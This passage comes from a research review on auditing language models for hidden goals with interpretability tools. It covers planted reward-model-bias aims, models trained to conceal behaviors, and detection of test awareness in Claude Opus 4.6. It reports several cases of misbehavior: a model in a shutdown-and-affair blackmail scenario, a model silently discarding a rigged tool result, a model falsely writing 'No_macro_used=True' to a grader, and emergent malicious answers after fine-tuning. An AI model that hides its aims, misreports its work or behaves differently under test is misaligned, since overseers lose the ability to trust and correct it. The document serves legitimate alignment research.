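Four teams searched for the model's aim without knowing it, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without the data failed. This is weak evidence that the data made the difference, because the one team that failed may have been less skilled.

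Later tests with AI agents support the same conclusion. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered the aim in 13 percent of runs. Its most useful tools were interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating documents. If so, it would help much less with an aim that no document describes.

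When many agents ran in parallel and another agent pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Ten independent runs with a 13 percent success rate would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, but someone would still have to identify the correct report.

### The same aim without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. They trained it and a new SAE only on generic text. But the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model under study, so its weights had already been trained on the Oxford documents.

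In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations for the tokens of its reply, and found one describing the behavior as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder uncovered the aim in 12 to 15 percent of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects chocolate with the other habits.

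This is good evidence that a verbal description can reveal a planted aim. But the test had some advantages that a real audit would lack:

- Earlier work had found a reward-model-bias feature just before the middle of the model, and the researchers trained the autoencoder at that layer. Autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.
- The researchers added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because the older rules gave it too little credit. The change seems reasonable, but it probably helped the autoencoder more than the other tools.

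The autoencoder also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviors. It mainly helped them connect a behavior they had already seen to the reason for it.

### Other planted behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior.

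With conversation alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, it did so in 58 percent. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model.

The labels helped in one case. A model trained to criticize AI regulation had active features with labels about AI governance and criticism of government. These labels led the agent to ask about AI policy, and its successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

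Another model secretly wrote code that returned a test's expected answers without solving the problem. Its SAE features had labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This label was relevant and probably correct, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor can't learn from a topic label what the model does with the topic.

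Sheshadri and colleagues computed an "honesty" direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and added it to the models' activations. The steered models often confessed to misbehavior they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. A confession under "honesty" steering is therefore weak evidence of a hidden aim.

### Does a model notice that it is being tested?

AI companies test models in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the staging may behave better than usual. Recent Claude models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 also recognizes tests when it doesn't say so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript they studied, the model did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its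 activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model flagged the transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test. On 186 explanations, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97 percent of the time. This agreement shows that the grader classifies explanations as people do, but not that the explanations are accurate about the model.

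Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognized a test, so the researchers made three changes that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected.

They first compared tests with real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The measure flagged 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. It flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

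Next they steered the model. To get the steering direction, they subtracted its activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding this direction should make the model represent its situation as more like a test, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The flagged share moved as expected on all six tests they tried.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run a sample in the lab. Realistic prompts should arouse less suspicion, and the flagged share fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, although several differences were within the noise.

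The researchers also checked 50 internal transcripts of people using Claude for coding, and the measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4 percent as a rough noise floor, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A test with 6 percent of its transcripts flagged is therefore not clearly above the noise. Small errors also add up, because one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentions a test, the measure will flag about 5 percent of transcripts.

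The two flagged conversations were about testing, but nobody was testing the model. The explanations may reflect test-like text in general rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested. All three results also fit this reading, because test prompts look like tests, rewriting removes the signs of a test, and steering inserts the subject of testing directly. A larger set of real conversations about exams and benchmarks would help separate the two readings.

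The measure can also miss recognition. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. Even tokens next to a written suspicion had explanations that did not mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's recognition of tests, so a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time. The three experiments do not test whether recognition changes what the model does, which is the most important question for judging its aims.

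### A plan to deceive, or a noticed mismatch?

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result, although it was instructed to report results accurately. Explanations of its activations referred to deception.

The references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive the user. The explanations also indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. To check this, the researchers traced which SAE features most influenced the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for 92 from the tool's result.

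The tracing depends on labels too, but the label "ends in 91" is easy to check with other sums. The tracing explains the number, but not why the model didn't mention the tool. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because explanations in the blackmail scenario missed suspicions that the model was writing down at the time. The lack of earlier references to deception therefore doesn't rule out an earlier plan.

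In another case, the researchers changed a description to see whether the model's behavior would change too. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewards even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

The researchers took the explanation at the end of the formula, where the model strongly represented the reward, and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then steered the model with this edit at that one token, as in the earlier rhyming experiment. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Unlike the rhyming edit, which contained the target word "mouse", this edit did not name the new answer, so it is less likely that the steering worked simply by promoting a word.

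However, an odd number is also what the user asked for and what the model gives without the formula, so an edit that erased the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. The random vector makes general disruption a less likely explanation but doesn't separate these two possibilities. To separate them, the researchers could change the request to ask for any number. Erasing the reward should then return the model to its usual mix of odd and even numbers, while a penalty should push it away from even ones. The original behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

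Audits in 2026 used such descriptions mostly to decide what to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations of one such transcript repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even at points before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

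The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, has less support for its account of why the model acted as it did. The model used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone can see that this line is false, but the further claim that the model meant to mislead a grader rests on the explanations.

### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. After OpenAI's GPT-4o learned from bad advice about car repairs, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. (This is not the Wang group that compared 90 SAEs.)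 They left the labels until last:

1. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They steered each of the top 1,000 features in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers, with no more than 10 percent of the text incoherent. Turning these features down also made the fine-tuned models less malicious.
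3. They named the ten features from their top-activating examples.

The strongest feature fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona" after they had chosen the features and tested steering, so a mistake in the name can't have affected the choice or the steering results.

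But the name also implies an explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model take on a character. The feature could also be labeled "offensive or criminal talk". Evidence from prompts that assign a character supports "persona", as does the written reasoning of some models trained to give bad answers, which mentions a "bad boy persona". Neither label covers misalignment in general. Turning the feature up produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Turning up a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did produce more factual errors.

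The feature may be useful even if its label is wrong. It became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still gave no malicious answers in the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. They add that their audit was easy because they already knew the bad behavior, could reproduce it, and had prompts that brought it out.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models and used labels at an earlier step. From the 200 features whose activity rose most in each fine-tuned model, they chose those with labels about subjects such as manipulation, sarcasm and evading rules. Of the 126 features they selected, 25 (about 20 percent) produced malicious answers when steered.

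They also steered 50 random features from the same top 200 in three of the models. The table gives the average share of malicious answers at each feature's best strength, with at most 10 percent of the answers incoherent.

| Model | Chosen by label | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is some of the best evidence that automated labels are informative about behavior. A feature's label helped predict its effect, while the increase in its activity did not. Even so, four out of five features with a promising label did not have the effect it suggested, so a label is a poor basis for a claim about one feature.

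A feature that can cause malicious answers need not be the one causing them in a fine-tuned model. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 produced such answers when Vetter and colleagues turned them up, but turning them down did not remove the behavior across different kinds of fine-tuning. Malicious answers are also not enough to show that a model has a malicious goal. The test consists of eight open-ended questions with 30 answers each, and Gemma's steered answers sometimes included a note that the cruel plans were hypothetical. A goal should also affect what a model does over a long task, or when pursuing it means giving something up.

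### A list of checks

Seven checks address the errors in these cases and in the earlier sections. The last column shows whether each check requires evidence of how the whole model behaves, rather than of when a feature fires.

| Check | Error it catches | Needs the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Read examples from the whole activation range | The label fits only the strongest firings | No |
| Reword and translate the inputs | The feature follows particular words or a script, not the concept | No |
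| Repeat the procedure with random features or a random model | The result would appear whatever the label | Only for claims about effects |
| Compare steering with random directions of equal strength | The size of the push causes the effect | Yes |
| Test a rival label that makes a different prediction | A topic passes for an aim, or a noticed mismatch for a plan | Usually |
| Try situations unlike those in training | A set of habits passes for an aim | Yes |
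| Search the training data | The account of where a behavior came from is wrong | Yes, because there must be a behavior to trace |

The first two checks take little effort for any feature, but researchers still skip them. Vetter and colleagues, for example, wrote descriptions of their features from the 1,000 most strongly activating documents out of a million. By rank 30,000, the average activation had fallen to between a third and a fifteenth of its value at rank 1,000.

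Testing a feature on reworded prompts can also strengthen a claim about it. In Lee and colleagues' study of personal information, the one feature that beat its random controls did so with all nine versions of the prompt, including one in Korean and one formatted as JSON. In a follow-up, the researchers chose 150 features by how often they fired just before the private details, and 146 of these had between half and twice the effect of a random direction.

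Searching the training data for text that matches a label also needs a comparison. Vetter and colleagues found web documents about villains and domination that strongly activated their features, but fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these human-written documents did not produce coherent malicious behavior. When GPT-4o mini used the documents to write new questions and answers, fine-tuning Gemma 3 on them made up to 10.4 percent of its answers malicious, compared with 4 percent for questions and answers based on random documents with the same settings. Both the subject matter and the form of the data contributed, so finding text that matches a label doesn't establish that the text caused the behavior.

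The model with the planted aim shows why a claim about goals needs to be tested in new situations. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases in the Oxford documents. A model that aimed at high reward scores would also exploit the other five, since its training documents described them, while a model that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to. A feature labeled "reward-model bias" could be active in either kind of model, so only their behavior on the five untrained biases can distinguish them. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a copy of this model based on Llama 3.3 70B, which Anthropic also trained on documents about 52 biases. Its creators tested it outside the situations it was trained on and concluded that it had adopted the aim.
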